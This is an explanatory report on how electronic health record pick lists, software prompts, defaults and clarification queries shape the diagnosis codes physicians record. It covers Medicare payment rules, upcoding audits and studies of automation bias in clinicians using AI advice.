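# How software prompts, clarification queries and default lists change the codes physicians record

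## What medical codes are, who chooses them and what they pay

A medical code is a short string of letters and digits that stands for a diagnosis or a service. Physicians and hospitals put codes on the claims they send to insurers, and in the United States the codes largely determine what the insurer pays. Health agencies and researchers also use the codes to count diseases, so a wrong code distorts the statistics as well as the bill.

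Most American physicians choose codes inside an electronic health record, the software in which they also write their notes. The software ranks the diagnoses in a search list, fills in some answers in advance, suggests conditions that the physician has not recorded and relays questions from billing staff. Any of these can change the code even if the patient's condition has not changed. Researchers have tried to measure how often that happens, and whether the new code is more accurate or only brings a higher payment. Most of their evidence is American because payment in the United States depends heavily on codes. European studies provide a useful comparison because the choice of code there may have little or no effect on payment.

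Much of the American evidence concerns Medicare, the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. In traditional Medicare, the government pays physicians and hospitals for the care they give. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a sum for each member, and the insurer pays for the care. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs both.

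### From the note to the claim

Suppose an 80-year-old man with diabetes sees his family doctor about a cough. During the visit, or at home that evening, she writes a note of what he told her, what she found and what she plans to do. She picks one or more codes for his diagnoses and one for the visit itself. Usually she types a few letters into a search box and chooses from a list of phrases, each linked to a code she may never look at. In some practices a coder, someone trained to turn notes into codes, reviews her choices. Billing software checks the claim for gaps and mismatches, such as a test that no diagnosis on the claim justifies, and sends it to the insurer, whose software checks it again. Hardly anyone outside the practice reads the note unless an auditor requests it, perhaps years later.

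A week later the man is in the hospital with pneumonia. Several physicians write notes over several days, and one of them writes a discharge summary. For a hospital stay, a professional coder usually chooses the codes by reading the whole record after the patient has gone home. The coder is not allowed to make a diagnosis. If blood tests suggest kidney injury but no physician has written that diagnosis, the coder must either leave the code out or send a physician a clarification query, which is a question asking the physician to clarify or add a diagnosis. Many hospitals also employ documentation specialists, often nurses, who read the notes during the stay and send queries sooner. Grouping software then turns the finished list of codes into a single payment category.

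### Diagnosis codes and visit levels

The diagnosis codes come from the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10), which the World Health Organization introduced in the 1990s. *Automatic International Classification of Diseases Coding System*, a paper on coding with language models, gives a count of about 69,000 diagnosis codes in the American version, compared with about 14,000 in the ninth revision. Much of the increase comes from added detail. For example, type 2 diabetes is coded E11.9 without complications, E11.22 with diabetic kidney disease, and E11.51 with damaged circulation in the limbs. If a doctor writes only "diabetes" in her note, a coder doesn't have enough information to choose among them.

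In traditional Medicare these distinctions make little difference to what an office doctor earns. The diagnosis code has to justify the service, but the payment depends on the visit level, a separate code, usually from 1 to 5, for how complex the visit was. Since 2021 physicians have been able to choose the level by either the total time they spent on the patient that day or the difficulty of the decisions. For a returning patient, 20 minutes supports level 3, 30 minutes level 4 and 40 minutes level 5. Difficulty depends on the number and seriousness of the problems, the tests and records the physician reviewed, and the risk of the treatment.

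A diagnosis can therefore raise the visit level indirectly. A simple cough would probably make the man's visit a level 3. If the doctor also finds that his diabetes is out of control and changes his prescription, she can justify level 4. A diagnosis counts towards the level only if she deals with it at the visit, so an auditor who reads a note full of copied problems has to work out which ones she dealt with.

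### Hospital stays

Medicare generally pays a hospital one fixed sum per stay, based on the stay's diagnosis-related group, or DRG. CMS assigns the DRG from the principal diagnosis (the condition found to have caused the admission), the secondary diagnoses, the procedures, and the patient's age, sex and discharge status. There are 768 groups for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to *FY 2027 Final IPPS MS-DRG Rate Comparison to FY 2026 Rates*, a spreadsheet from HFMA, an association of hospital finance managers. Each group has a relative weight, which measures how costly its patients are compared with the average Medicare patient. The hospital receives the weight multiplied by a base rate, adjusted for factors such as local wages and whether it is a teaching hospital.

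Secondary diagnoses affect payment because many conditions have two or three groups that differ only in what else was wrong with the patient. CMS lists the diagnoses that count as a complication or comorbidity and, separately, those that count as a major one. In CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual*, simple pneumonia falls into DRG 195 if the patient has neither, DRG 194 with a complication or comorbidity and DRG 193 with a major one. Uncomplicated diabetes is on neither list, so the 80-year-old's stay belongs in DRG 195. If a physician also documents acute respiratory failure, which is on the major list, that diagnosis alone moves the stay to DRG 193, the best-paid of the three, even if the antibiotics and the number of nights are the same.

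The Wisconsin Hospital Association (2026) gives the final base rates for fiscal year 2026 as $6,752.61 for operating costs and $524.15 for capital. A stay with a weight of 1.0 therefore paid $7,276.76 before adjustments, and each 0.1 of weight added about $728. CMS resets the weights each year. If two tiers hypothetically differed by 0.4, one added diagnosis that moved a stay to the higher tier would bring the hospital about $2,900 more.

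Hospital managers track the combined effect through the case-mix index, which Optum, a company that sells coding manuals, defines as the average of the DRG weights at a hospital over a given period. A hospital with 10,000 Medicare stays a year would gain about $3.6 million at the 2026 rates if its index rose by 0.05. The index rises when patients are sicker, but also when physicians describe the same patients more fully.

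### Risk scores in Medicare Advantage

More than half of eligible Medicare beneficiaries are now in Medicare Advantage, where diagnosis codes help set the payment. CMS multiplies a base rate by each member's risk score, which estimates the member's costs relative to those of the average person in traditional Medicare. The score starts from age, sex and a few other facts, and rises with diagnoses that fall into groups CMS calls hierarchical condition categories, or HCCs. If a member's diagnoses fall into several categories for different severities of the same disease, only the most severe category counts.

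Diagnoses from one year set the payment for the next, so a chronic illness that nobody codes this year adds nothing to next year's payment. A diagnosis counts only if it comes from a hospital stay, a hospital outpatient visit or a face-to-face visit with a clinician, and if the medical record supports it.

*The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, shows how much one code can be worth. In 2022, a plan would have received $6,726 for the year for an 80-year-old man not on Medicaid, based on his demographic details alone. A code for diabetes without complications added $1,284, for a total of $8,010. A code for vascular disease added another $3,620, or 45 percent, for a total of $11,630. The plan would have received that $3,620 whether or not anyone treated the vascular disease.

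These amounts belong to an older version of the payment model, V24. Between 2024 and 2026 CMS phased in V28, which leaves out many of the diagnoses that Medicare Advantage plans recorded much more often than traditional Medicare did. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organization KFF, reports that the change substantially narrowed the vascular disease category. V28 did not remove the incentive to record more diagnoses. MedPAC (2026) found that, among the ten conditions that contributed most to the coding gap, the excluded codes accounted for 30 percent of the difference in coding rates. The other 70 percent remains, mostly in diabetes, heart failure, chronic lung disease and morbid obesity.

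KFF works through an example under the 2026 rules. A 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure belongs to a plan that receives $12,000 a year for an average member, and his raw risk score is 1.034. CMS divides this by 1.067 to keep the national average at 1, then takes off 5.9 percent, a cut it applies to every plan to offset heavier coding. The result is 0.912, or $10,943 a year. If the plan reviews his chart and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, his raw score rises by 0.186 and the payment rises by nearly $2,000, to $12,911.

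The money goes to the plan, and the doctor who chose the code may receive none of it. But some plans give medical groups a share of the payment for each member, which is called subcapitation, so those groups gain from a fuller list of diagnoses too. Plans can also collect diagnoses without the patient's own doctor, by reviewing charts or sending a clinician to the patient's home for a health assessment.

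### Upcoding, undercoding and coding intensity

Upcoding means recording more than the patient's condition and care justify. In the Star Tribune's *Why UnitedHealth’s Medicare Advantage program is under attack* (2025), the Boston physician Nancy Keating describes a patient whose home assessment by a UnitedHealth clinician listed diabetes with complications, morbid obesity and chronic pain. According to Keating, the woman had blood sugar in the pre-diabetic range, was obese but not morbidly so, and had no pain. UnitedHealth told the newspaper that it could not respond to the account directly, that most diagnoses from home visits do not generate payments, and that government auditors had validated roughly 90 percent of the conditions it was paid for over a five-year period.

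Other audits have gone much worse for insurers. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2025) cites audits by the health department's inspector general of at least 30 Medicare Advantage contracts, in which medical records did not support 70 percent of the diagnosis codes examined. The inspector general had picked diagnoses with a high risk of error, so the 70 percent figure does not apply to codes in general.

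Undercoding is the opposite error, recording less than the patient's condition and care support. To measure one form of it, MedPAC took 52 categories of chronic illness that should persist in nearly every patient and checked whether people who had the code in 2022 had it, or a more severe one, again in 2023. Fewer than half of patients kept the code in seven of the 52 categories in traditional Medicare and in five in Medicare Advantage. Coding was less complete in traditional Medicare than in Medicare Advantage for 35 of the 52. Some gaps are not errors, since a doctor need not code a stable condition that she no longer treats. The method also cannot detect an illness that nobody ever coded.

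Coding intensity is a broader measure of how many codes are recorded, and how severe they are, for patients in a given state of health. MedPAC estimates it by comparing the risk scores of people in Medicare Advantage with those of people in traditional Medicare who match them in age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and residence in an institution. It attributes the remaining difference to coding. For 2026, it projects that Medicare Advantage scores will be about 10 percent higher, or about 4 percent higher after the standard 5.9 percent cut, which comes to $22 billion in extra payments. UnitedHealth disputes MedPAC's estimates and says its members really have more health problems.

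High coding intensity does not prove upcoding, because a plan also raises it by adding diagnoses that doctors wrongly left out. Even these accurate additions cost Medicare money. CMS calculates the price of each condition from traditional Medicare's records, where doctors leave out many diagnoses. The cost of treating the unrecorded illnesses is therefore included in the prices of the recorded ones, making those prices too high. When a plan records every diagnosis, Medicare pays the inflated prices for the full list.

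### Why both errors are common

Clinicians find it hard to choose the right codes even when no payment is at stake. Horsky, Drucker and Ramelson (2017), in *Accuracy and Completeness of Clinical Coding Using ICD-10 for Ambulatory Visits*, asked 23 clinicians to code six standardized scenarios in two electronic record systems. Just over half of the codes they entered were appropriate, and they left out about a quarter of the codes they should have entered. The scenarios on diabetes and on Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, produced the most inappropriate codes and the most variation. Clinicians omitted secondary diagnoses more often than the main reason for the visit, and the codes they missed most were those for immunization, dependence on dialysis and nicotine dependence. They also typed very different search terms for the same diagnosis, so they may well have been choosing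 from different lists. The shares are rough because only 23 clinicians took part, but everyone coded the same cases, so differences between patients cannot explain the variation in their codes.

Clinicians in real clinics also work under time pressure. In *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes*, a study of four public hospitals in Tasmania, raters judged 66.8 percent of the codes clinicians assigned to be accurate and 4.3 percent to be plainly incorrect. The rest were vague or incomplete. The raters agreed with each other on accuracy only 69.3 percent of the time. Every accuracy figure in this field calls for caution because experts can disagree about which code is right.

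Professional coders have more time and training than physicians, but they depend on what physicians wrote. The move to ICD-10 also slowed coders down, according to *Automatic International Classification of Diseases Coding System*, because finding the right code took more interpretation of the record's text. Because there are many codes, little time and incomplete notes, some errors would raise payment and others would lower it even if nobody had a reason to prefer the higher-paying code.

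### Where software enters the choice

Software enters this process through lists and defaults, prompts, and queries. When a clinician searches for a code, lists and defaults determine which diagnosis she sees first and which option stays selected if she changes nothing. Prompts appear without a search. For example, a tool may find an abnormal kidney test or a diagnosis from last year and suggest a condition for her to accept or dismiss. Coding or documentation staff, or software that does part of their work, usually send clarification queries after she has written the note. AI scribes act earlier, listening to the visit and drafting the note, and some also suggest codes. The clinician can overrule any of these, but people tend to follow automated suggestions instead of checking for themselves, which researchers call automation bias.

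## Why people accept a suggested answer

Research on automation bias began in aviation and spread to medicine as clinicians started using software that warns about drugs or marks suspicious areas on a scan. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard definition, in which people rely on the software's cue as a shortcut instead of searching carefully for information.

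Automation bias leads people to follow wrong suggestions (commission errors) and to miss things because the software did not flag them (omission errors). For example, a coding tool might find one abnormal kidney test in the chart of the 80-year-old man with diabetes and suggest diabetic kidney disease. If his doctor accepts without noticing that the repeat test was normal, she makes a commission error. If diabetes has damaged the nerves in his feet and the tool suggests nothing, she makes an omission error by leaving the nerve damage off the claim, even though her own note describes it.

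### Anchoring, defaults and reasonable trust

Anchoring, the pull of a first piece of information on later judgments, is another reason people accept suggestions. A doctor who reads someone else's estimate before making her own tends to end up too close to it, even if she examines the evidence carefully. This can happen whether the estimate comes from a colleague or a computer. Anchoring and automation bias overlap when software supplies the first answer. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgment.

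A default can influence people who don't trust the software. If a drug order opens with 30 tablets already filled in, a doctor may leave the number alone because she trusts it or because changing it takes two more clicks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions marked as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. People with a more favorable view of AI also corrected fewer.

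Doctors may also accept a suggestion because they reasonably trust the tool. Suppose a tool is right nine times in ten and a doctor working alone is right seven times in ten. If she always follows the tool, she will be wrong one time in ten instead of three, and all of her errors will be commission errors. Her trust becomes a bias when she could have recognized a wrong suggestion from easily available information but did not look.

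*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 errors and abandoned 23 right answers.

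When physicians were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 64.3 percent of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6 percent of the time and gave up a right answer in about one case in three. They would almost never have kept their own answer if they had trusted the AI blindly, so they did distinguish good advice from bad. They had all committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which probably made them harder to sway than doctors who see the suggestion first.

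People also make too little use of good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without the language model GPT-4. Those with the model scored a median of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, while the model alone scored 92 percent. The trial did not establish why the model helped the physicians so little.

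### Measuring the harm of a wrong suggestion

People make mistakes without any software, so counting every wrong answer that follows a wrong suggestion overstates the harm. The better measure is the error rate after a wrong suggestion minus the error rate with no suggestion. If 60 of 100 doctors choose a wrong code after a wrong suggestion and 45 of 100 do so with no suggestion, the suggestion raises the error rate by 15 percentage points. This correction matters a great deal in coding, where Horsky and colleagues found that clinicians make many errors unaided.

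Lyell and colleagues asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients each. Every patient's list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. The software warned about the dangerous drug for three patients, gave no warnings for another three, and for the remaining three missed the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the drug reference inside the system.

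The students missed 49.1 percent of the dangerous drugs without software, 8.3 percent with correct warnings and 77.8 percent with the faulty software. The omission effect is therefore 28.7 points. Without the unaided condition, the software would have seemed responsible for all 77.8. The commission effect was larger, at 56.9 points. Students left out a safe drug in 64.3 percent of the cases with a false warning and 7.4 percent of the cases without software. Some of that difference may be caution, since a student who is unsure about a drug has good reason to leave it out after a warning.

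A hospital might still want the software, because correct warnings reduced missed errors by more (40.8 points) than faulty software increased them (28.7 points). If the students' behavior stayed the same, they would miss fewer dangerous drugs with the software than without it as long as it caught more than about 41 percent of those drugs. This estimate leaves out false warnings and assumes that people would treat a poor tool as they treated this one.

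In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system, and the experiment had no condition without suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3 percent correctly when it was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong.

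The gap between those figures combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that the researchers acknowledged they had no comparison with radiologists reading without AI. The AI system was also simulated, and Sánchez considers its share of wrong suggestions far higher than that of products in clinical use. The experiment is good evidence that a wrong rating can mislead even very experienced readers, but it gives no estimate of how often that happens with today's systems.

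In a 2026 eye-tracking study, which Sánchez also describes, ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI marks. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers looked at those cases less often and for shorter periods. The absence of a mark seems to have changed where they looked, which is how an omission error would come about. The study is small, and the researchers chose a set of cases with many AI errors.

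Language models give their advice in fluent prose, usually with reasons. *Trust or Verify?*, a 2025 protocol by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, describes a randomized trial of how errors in that advice affect physicians' diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unaltered. The other received versions in which the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six cases.

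Physicians given unaltered advice from the model scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment the difference was 14 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The group given faulty advice named the correct diagnosis first in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the other group. Consulting the model was optional, but according to NEJM Clinician about 70 percent of the physicians in both groups did. Because the researchers planted the errors themselves, the result does not depend much on the age of the model.

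This trial, too, lacks a group without AI. If unaided physicians would have scored 75 percent on the same cases, the planted errors lowered the second group's score by less than two points, and most of the gap is help that group did not get. If unaided physicians would have scored 85 percent, the errors caused the whole gap. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include an unaided baseline. Wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below it.

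### Small shifts across a cut-off

Many medical judgments are estimates that someone then turns into a category, so a suggestion that shifts the estimate slightly can have a large effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and again two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. Each round included a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a working system that did well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

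On average, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth with AI. To measure the AI's influence, the researchers modeled each final estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. The expert's own estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44. With the countdown, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. A weight near one half can be reasonable, since averaging two independent estimates is often sensible. But the AI still influenced the experts, though less, when its estimates were poor.

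To measure automation bias, the researchers used a stricter count based on a cut-off of 25 percent tumor cells, the minimum for one type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7 percent, an expert moved from the correct side of the cut-off to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In 29 cases the AI moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one. So the AI improved the average estimate but did slightly more harm than good at the cut-off. The 7 percent is probably slightly too high as a measure of the AI's influence, because some experts close to 25 percent would have changed sides on a second look anyway, and no group made its estimates twice without AI to show how many.

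Visit levels have similar cut-offs. Suppose a doctor thinks she spent 27 minutes with a returning patient, but her software shows 34. If she gives the software's figure a weight of 0.44, she ends up at about 30 minutes, and a level 3 visit becomes a level 4. A count of accepted suggestions would miss this effect because she did not accept the software's figure.

### What makes people check less

Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research showing that users rely more on highly accurate automation and so are less able to notice when it fails. A more accurate tool makes fewer mistakes, but users are more likely to miss each one. The total number of errors still falls unless the loss of vigilance outweighs the gain in accuracy, and only a comparison with unaided work can show which is larger.

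People also defer more when an answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Visible evidence should make checking easier, but it can also mislead. In the dermatology study, physicians who judged that none of the AI's citations supported its wrong answer kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, but the difference is large. A coding tool that shows a line from the chart beside its suggestion could mislead in the same way if the line mentions the disease without establishing that the patient has it.

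Less experienced clinicians are more easily swayed by a suggested answer. The most junior radiologists in the mammography experiment did worst with wrong ratings, and they were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a scan was. The pathologists with more years in practice relied less on the AI. But very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the scans wrong when the suggestion was wrong, so requiring a senior clinician to review each suggestion would offer limited protection.

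The evidence that workload makes people more likely to accept a suggestion is fairly weak. Lyell and colleagues interrupted students during a task and gave them longer drug lists, and neither changed the size of the effect. The longer lists may not have been hard enough, because students without software made about as many errors on them as on the short ones. Among the pathologists, the rate of harmful changes stayed at 7 percent with the countdown. However, the countdown made the resulting estimates worse, with an average error of 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it, and increased the pathologists' overall reliance on the AI. A countdown is also a poor imitation of a full clinic, where the pressure comes from the number of patients waiting.

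Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A clarification query from a nurse could therefore steer a physician about as strongly as a software prompt.

### Training, reminders and warning lights

Telling people to be careful has not worked well. The students in the prescribing experiment knew that the alerts could be wrong and had the drug reference in the same system. Lyell and colleagues conclude that earlier attempts to prevent automation bias, including training about the bias, practice with software that fails and prompts to verify, had little success. Part of the difficulty is that some people look at the information that would expose the mistake but do not take it in, which researchers call "looking but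 not seeing". A reminder may get a doctor to open the chart, but she can still miss the relevant line.

The 20-hour course did not stop faulty advice from misleading the physicians in Pakistan. Sánchez points out that every participant had taken it, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Explanations do not reliably prevent such errors either. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on testing medical language models, cites a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

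A more specific warning has had some success. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomized 72 physicians with AI training, who diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had again planted errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a color-coded accuracy rating computed from three other language models' ratings. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

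The warning may have helped because it identified which cases to check, while a general reminder applies equally to all of them. But the warning is also an automated suggestion. If the three models make the same mistake as the first one, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong answer and has even less reason to check. This trial had no group without AI either, so it cannot show whether the warned physicians did as well as they would have done alone.

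### What differs when the answer is a code

None of these experiments involved billing codes, but the conditions that encourage people to accept a suggestion are common in coding. A doctor finishing her notes in the evening has little time, and confirming a diagnosis may mean reading several years of records. If her tool is usually right, she will have learned to expect its next suggestion to be right too.

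A wrong code is also less likely to be noticed than a dangerous drug, which can make a patient ill within hours, or a cancer that a radiologist misses, which usually becomes apparent later. If the 80-year-old man's record wrongly lists diabetic kidney disease, he won't feel any effect, and his doctor may never learn of the mistake, in which case she has no reason to trust the tool less. The code may still harm him if another doctor later withholds a drug because of a disease he does not have. A tool that searches old records for diagnoses to suggest may also find last year's mistake and propose it again.

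The participants in these experiments had nothing to gain from a wrong answer, but a wrong code may pay more than the right one. A physician who accepts a higher-weighted code may have failed to check it, or she may know that her medical group shares in the payment. Randomizing the suggestions would show how much they change the codes, but not why physicians accept them. Comparing wrong suggestions that raise payment with equally plausible wrong suggestions that lower it would help distinguish these explanations. If physicians accept both equally often, inattention is enough to explain what they do.

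The organization that pays for the tool also has more financial reason to correct omission errors, which may cost it revenue, than commission errors, which may bring revenue in, at least until an audit. It might therefore choose a tool that searches mainly for diagnoses that raise payment. The eye-tracking study suggests that doctors may then give less attention to whatever the tool leaves unmarked, including diagnoses that matter to the patient but bring in no revenue.

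Measuring automation bias requires a known correct answer. Lyell and colleagues chose unambiguous prescribing errors, but in coding even expert raters often disagree, as they did in the Tasmanian study. An experimenter can restrict a study to cases with one clearly correct code, but that would exclude borderline cases, where a suggestion probably has the most influence.

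## Pick lists, search order and preselected options

When a doctor searches for a diagnosis, the software compares what she types with a catalogue of phrases and lists the closest matches first. On paper, she would have ticked a box on a superbill, a printed sheet of up to 100 or 200 diagnoses that her practice used often. Woo and Pfeffer (2014), in *Provider Diagnosis Selection in the Era of Electronic Health Records*, argue that the superbill already steered physicians toward the printed diagnoses, which were convenient and looked approved, while rarer ones had to be written in.

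Electronic records also steer doctors by how they list diagnoses. An orthopedist may see a ready-made list of orthopedic diagnoses and never search for others. An order set, which is a bundle of orders for a common situation, often comes with its own short list of diagnoses. Woo and Pfeffer describe a set for cough that offers pneumonia, acid reflux and acute bronchitis. Doctors can also save their own favorites. If the 80-year-old man's doctor has saved "type 2 diabetes without complications", that phrase is one click away at every visit, but she has to search to record the nerve damage in his feet. Some systems also show the HCC beside each search result, so a doctor choosing between two similar phrases can see which one counts towards a Medicare Advantage payment. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of that label by itself.

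Software systems rank search results by different rules. Researchers once entered the same diagnoses into four British general-practice systems and got an average of 19.3 codes per search, with system averages ranging from 12.7 to 35.2. They could not detect a consistent order. Some systems moved frequently used codes up the list, so two practices with the same software saw different lists. This ranking can reinforce itself, because codes near the top are chosen more often and therefore stay there.

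At Hospital Clínic de Barcelona, clinicians typed a problem in Spanish or Catalan, and the software returned up to five standard terms, ranked by confidence. Asensio Blasco, Borrat Frigola and colleagues (2025), in *From Admission to Discharge*, analyzed 117,147 entries from 2024. Clinicians chose the first suggestion 54.6 percent of the time and a lower-ranked one 24.8 percent of the time. In the remaining 20.6 percent they chose none, and the text went to a documentation specialist.

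When clinicians accepted a term, they chose the first one about two times in three. The top position may have influenced their choice, but careful clinicians would also usually choose the first term if the software usually ranked the right one first. The hospital would have had to shuffle the order for a random share of entries to separate the two explanations. Asensio Blasco and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot verify whether the chosen term matched what the clinician meant.

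### The code behind the phrase

The people who build the catalogue decide which code each phrase leads to, and the doctor may never see that decision. Many of these links changed at once when American health care switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015. In *Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording*, Stewart, Lu and colleagues (2019) followed monthly diagnosis rates in ten health systems with more than 8 million members. Rates for seven of eight groups of mental illness stayed level or changed slowly. The rate for the eighth, psychoses other than schizophrenia, dropped immediately from 48 to 33 patients per 100,000, with the largest drop among people aged 65 and over.

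The researchers then examined the search phrases at two of the ten sites. At the site with the larger drop, 31 phrases had led to the old code for unspecified psychosis. Eleven contained "confusion" and five contained "dementia". Only 16 of the 31 now led to the corresponding new code. The confusion and dementia phrases led instead to disorientation, another diagnosis or no code. At the site with the smaller drop, 13 of the 14 phrases had already contained "psychosis".

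Under the old links, a doctor could record a psychosis by picking "confusion" for an old man with an infection. Stewart and colleagues did not check the new diagnoses against patients' charts, and they examined the links at only two sites. But their earlier work had found that many first diagnoses of psychosis, especially in older adults, had no clear record of psychotic symptoms. The lower rate is therefore probably more accurate.

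A similar fault in an index cost Medicare money. Kwashiorkor is a severe protein deficiency that mostly affects children during famines and is rare in the United States. Its ICD-9 code, 260, counted as a major complication and could raise the payment for a hospital stay. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CMS Did Not Adequately Address Discrepancies in the Coding Classification for Kwashiorkor* (2017) traces the problem to a contradiction in the code book. The alphabetical index also listed code 260 for four other terms, including "protein malnutrition", while the numerical list reserved it for kwashiorkor. The rules required coders to check the numerical list before using any code from the index, but evidently many did not.

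The auditors took 4,393 claims with code 260 from 25 hospitals. For 2,248 of them, removing the code would not have changed the payment. The auditors checked the medical records for the other 2,145 and found that the code was right in only one. The errors led to overpayments of about $6 million. The auditors applied the same proportion to other hospitals that used the code often and estimated a national loss of about $102 million from 2006 to 2014, though their sample was not random.

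Some hospitals blamed their software. Christus Saint Vincent in Santa Fe had billed 115 claims with code 260, all of them wrongly. In a letter included in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Christus Saint Vincent Regional Medical Center Incorrectly Billed Medicare Inpatient Claims* (2014), the hospital attributed the errors to a fault in a 3M grouping product that 3M corrected in early 2010. The number of wrong claims fell to two in 2011 and none in 2012. At Mother Frances Hospital in Tyler, Texas, all 160 claims were wrong, according to the same office's *Mother Frances Hospital Incorrectly Billed Medicare Inpatient Claims With Kwashiorkor*. Hospital officials blamed misread guidelines, the coding software and bad advice from a consultant.

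A hospital facing a repayment has an obvious reason to blame its software. The timing in Santa Fe fits that explanation, but it could also reflect the American Hospital Association's announcement in late 2009 that code 260 was for kwashiorkor only. In 86 of the 115 Santa Fe claims, code 260 added no money because the claim already had another diagnosis at least as severe, which is better evidence of a mechanical error than the timing. A coder trying to increase revenue had no need to add the code to those claims, although one who added it out of habit would have produced the same pattern.

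Payment probably still mattered. Medicare claims carrying the code rose from about 11,000 in 2006 to about 45,000 in 2009. The auditors treat the faulty index as a cause of losses from 2006 on, so the index alone can't easily explain the rise. In October 2007, Medicare introduced payment groups with separate tiers for complications and major complications. Hospitals may have begun to look harder for malnutrition then, while the index supplied the wrong code for it.

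Use of the code collapsed after the 2009 announcement, and ICD-10 removed the contradiction in 2015, but malnutrition coding remained unreliable. In a later audit of severe malnutrition codes, the HHS Office of Inspector General found 164 sampled claims in which the hospital should have used a milder malnutrition code or none, and estimated overpayments of $1 billion for fiscal years 2016 and 2017. Because errors continued after the index was corrected, the faulty index cannot fully explain them.

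### The Munich eye hospital

The fullest account of what happens when physicians get a pick list comes from the University Eye Hospital in Munich, where extra codes brought no extra money. When the hospital kept paper records, an ophthalmologist wrote the diagnosis by hand on the first page, and office staff typed it into the computer. Doctors could look up codes on a web page, but it recognized few keywords, and they did not need to be logged in while they wrote. Many probably used codes they knew by heart.

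In *The influence of a specific ophthalmological electronic health record on ICD-10 coding*, Kortüm, Hirneiß and colleagues (2016) compared the first six months of 2013, before the new electronic record, with the first six months of 2014. Four buttons beside the record's table of diagnoses let doctors enter a code directly, use a search engine that tolerated typing errors, open a list of the 50 most frequent diagnoses, or copy a diagnosis from an earlier visit. The study counted all of an outpatient's visits in a quarter as one case.

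| | January–June 2013 | January–June 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatient cases | 17,493 | 18,538 |
| Diagnoses per scheduled case | 1.10 | 1.47 |
| Diagnoses per emergency case | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| Different diagnoses used per week | 156.2 | 186.8 |
| Uses of the code for a lens implant | 301 | 1,132 |
| Uses of the code for an eye examination | 1,649 | 1,161 |

Most of the additional lens-implant codes probably record implants that previously went uncoded. An artificial lens is permanent and easy to see on examination, and doctors have little reason to record one that isn't there. The drop in use of the examination code also looks like an improvement. Staff had used it as a catch-all to close cases, and clerks may have entered it when the doctor had written no diagnosis.

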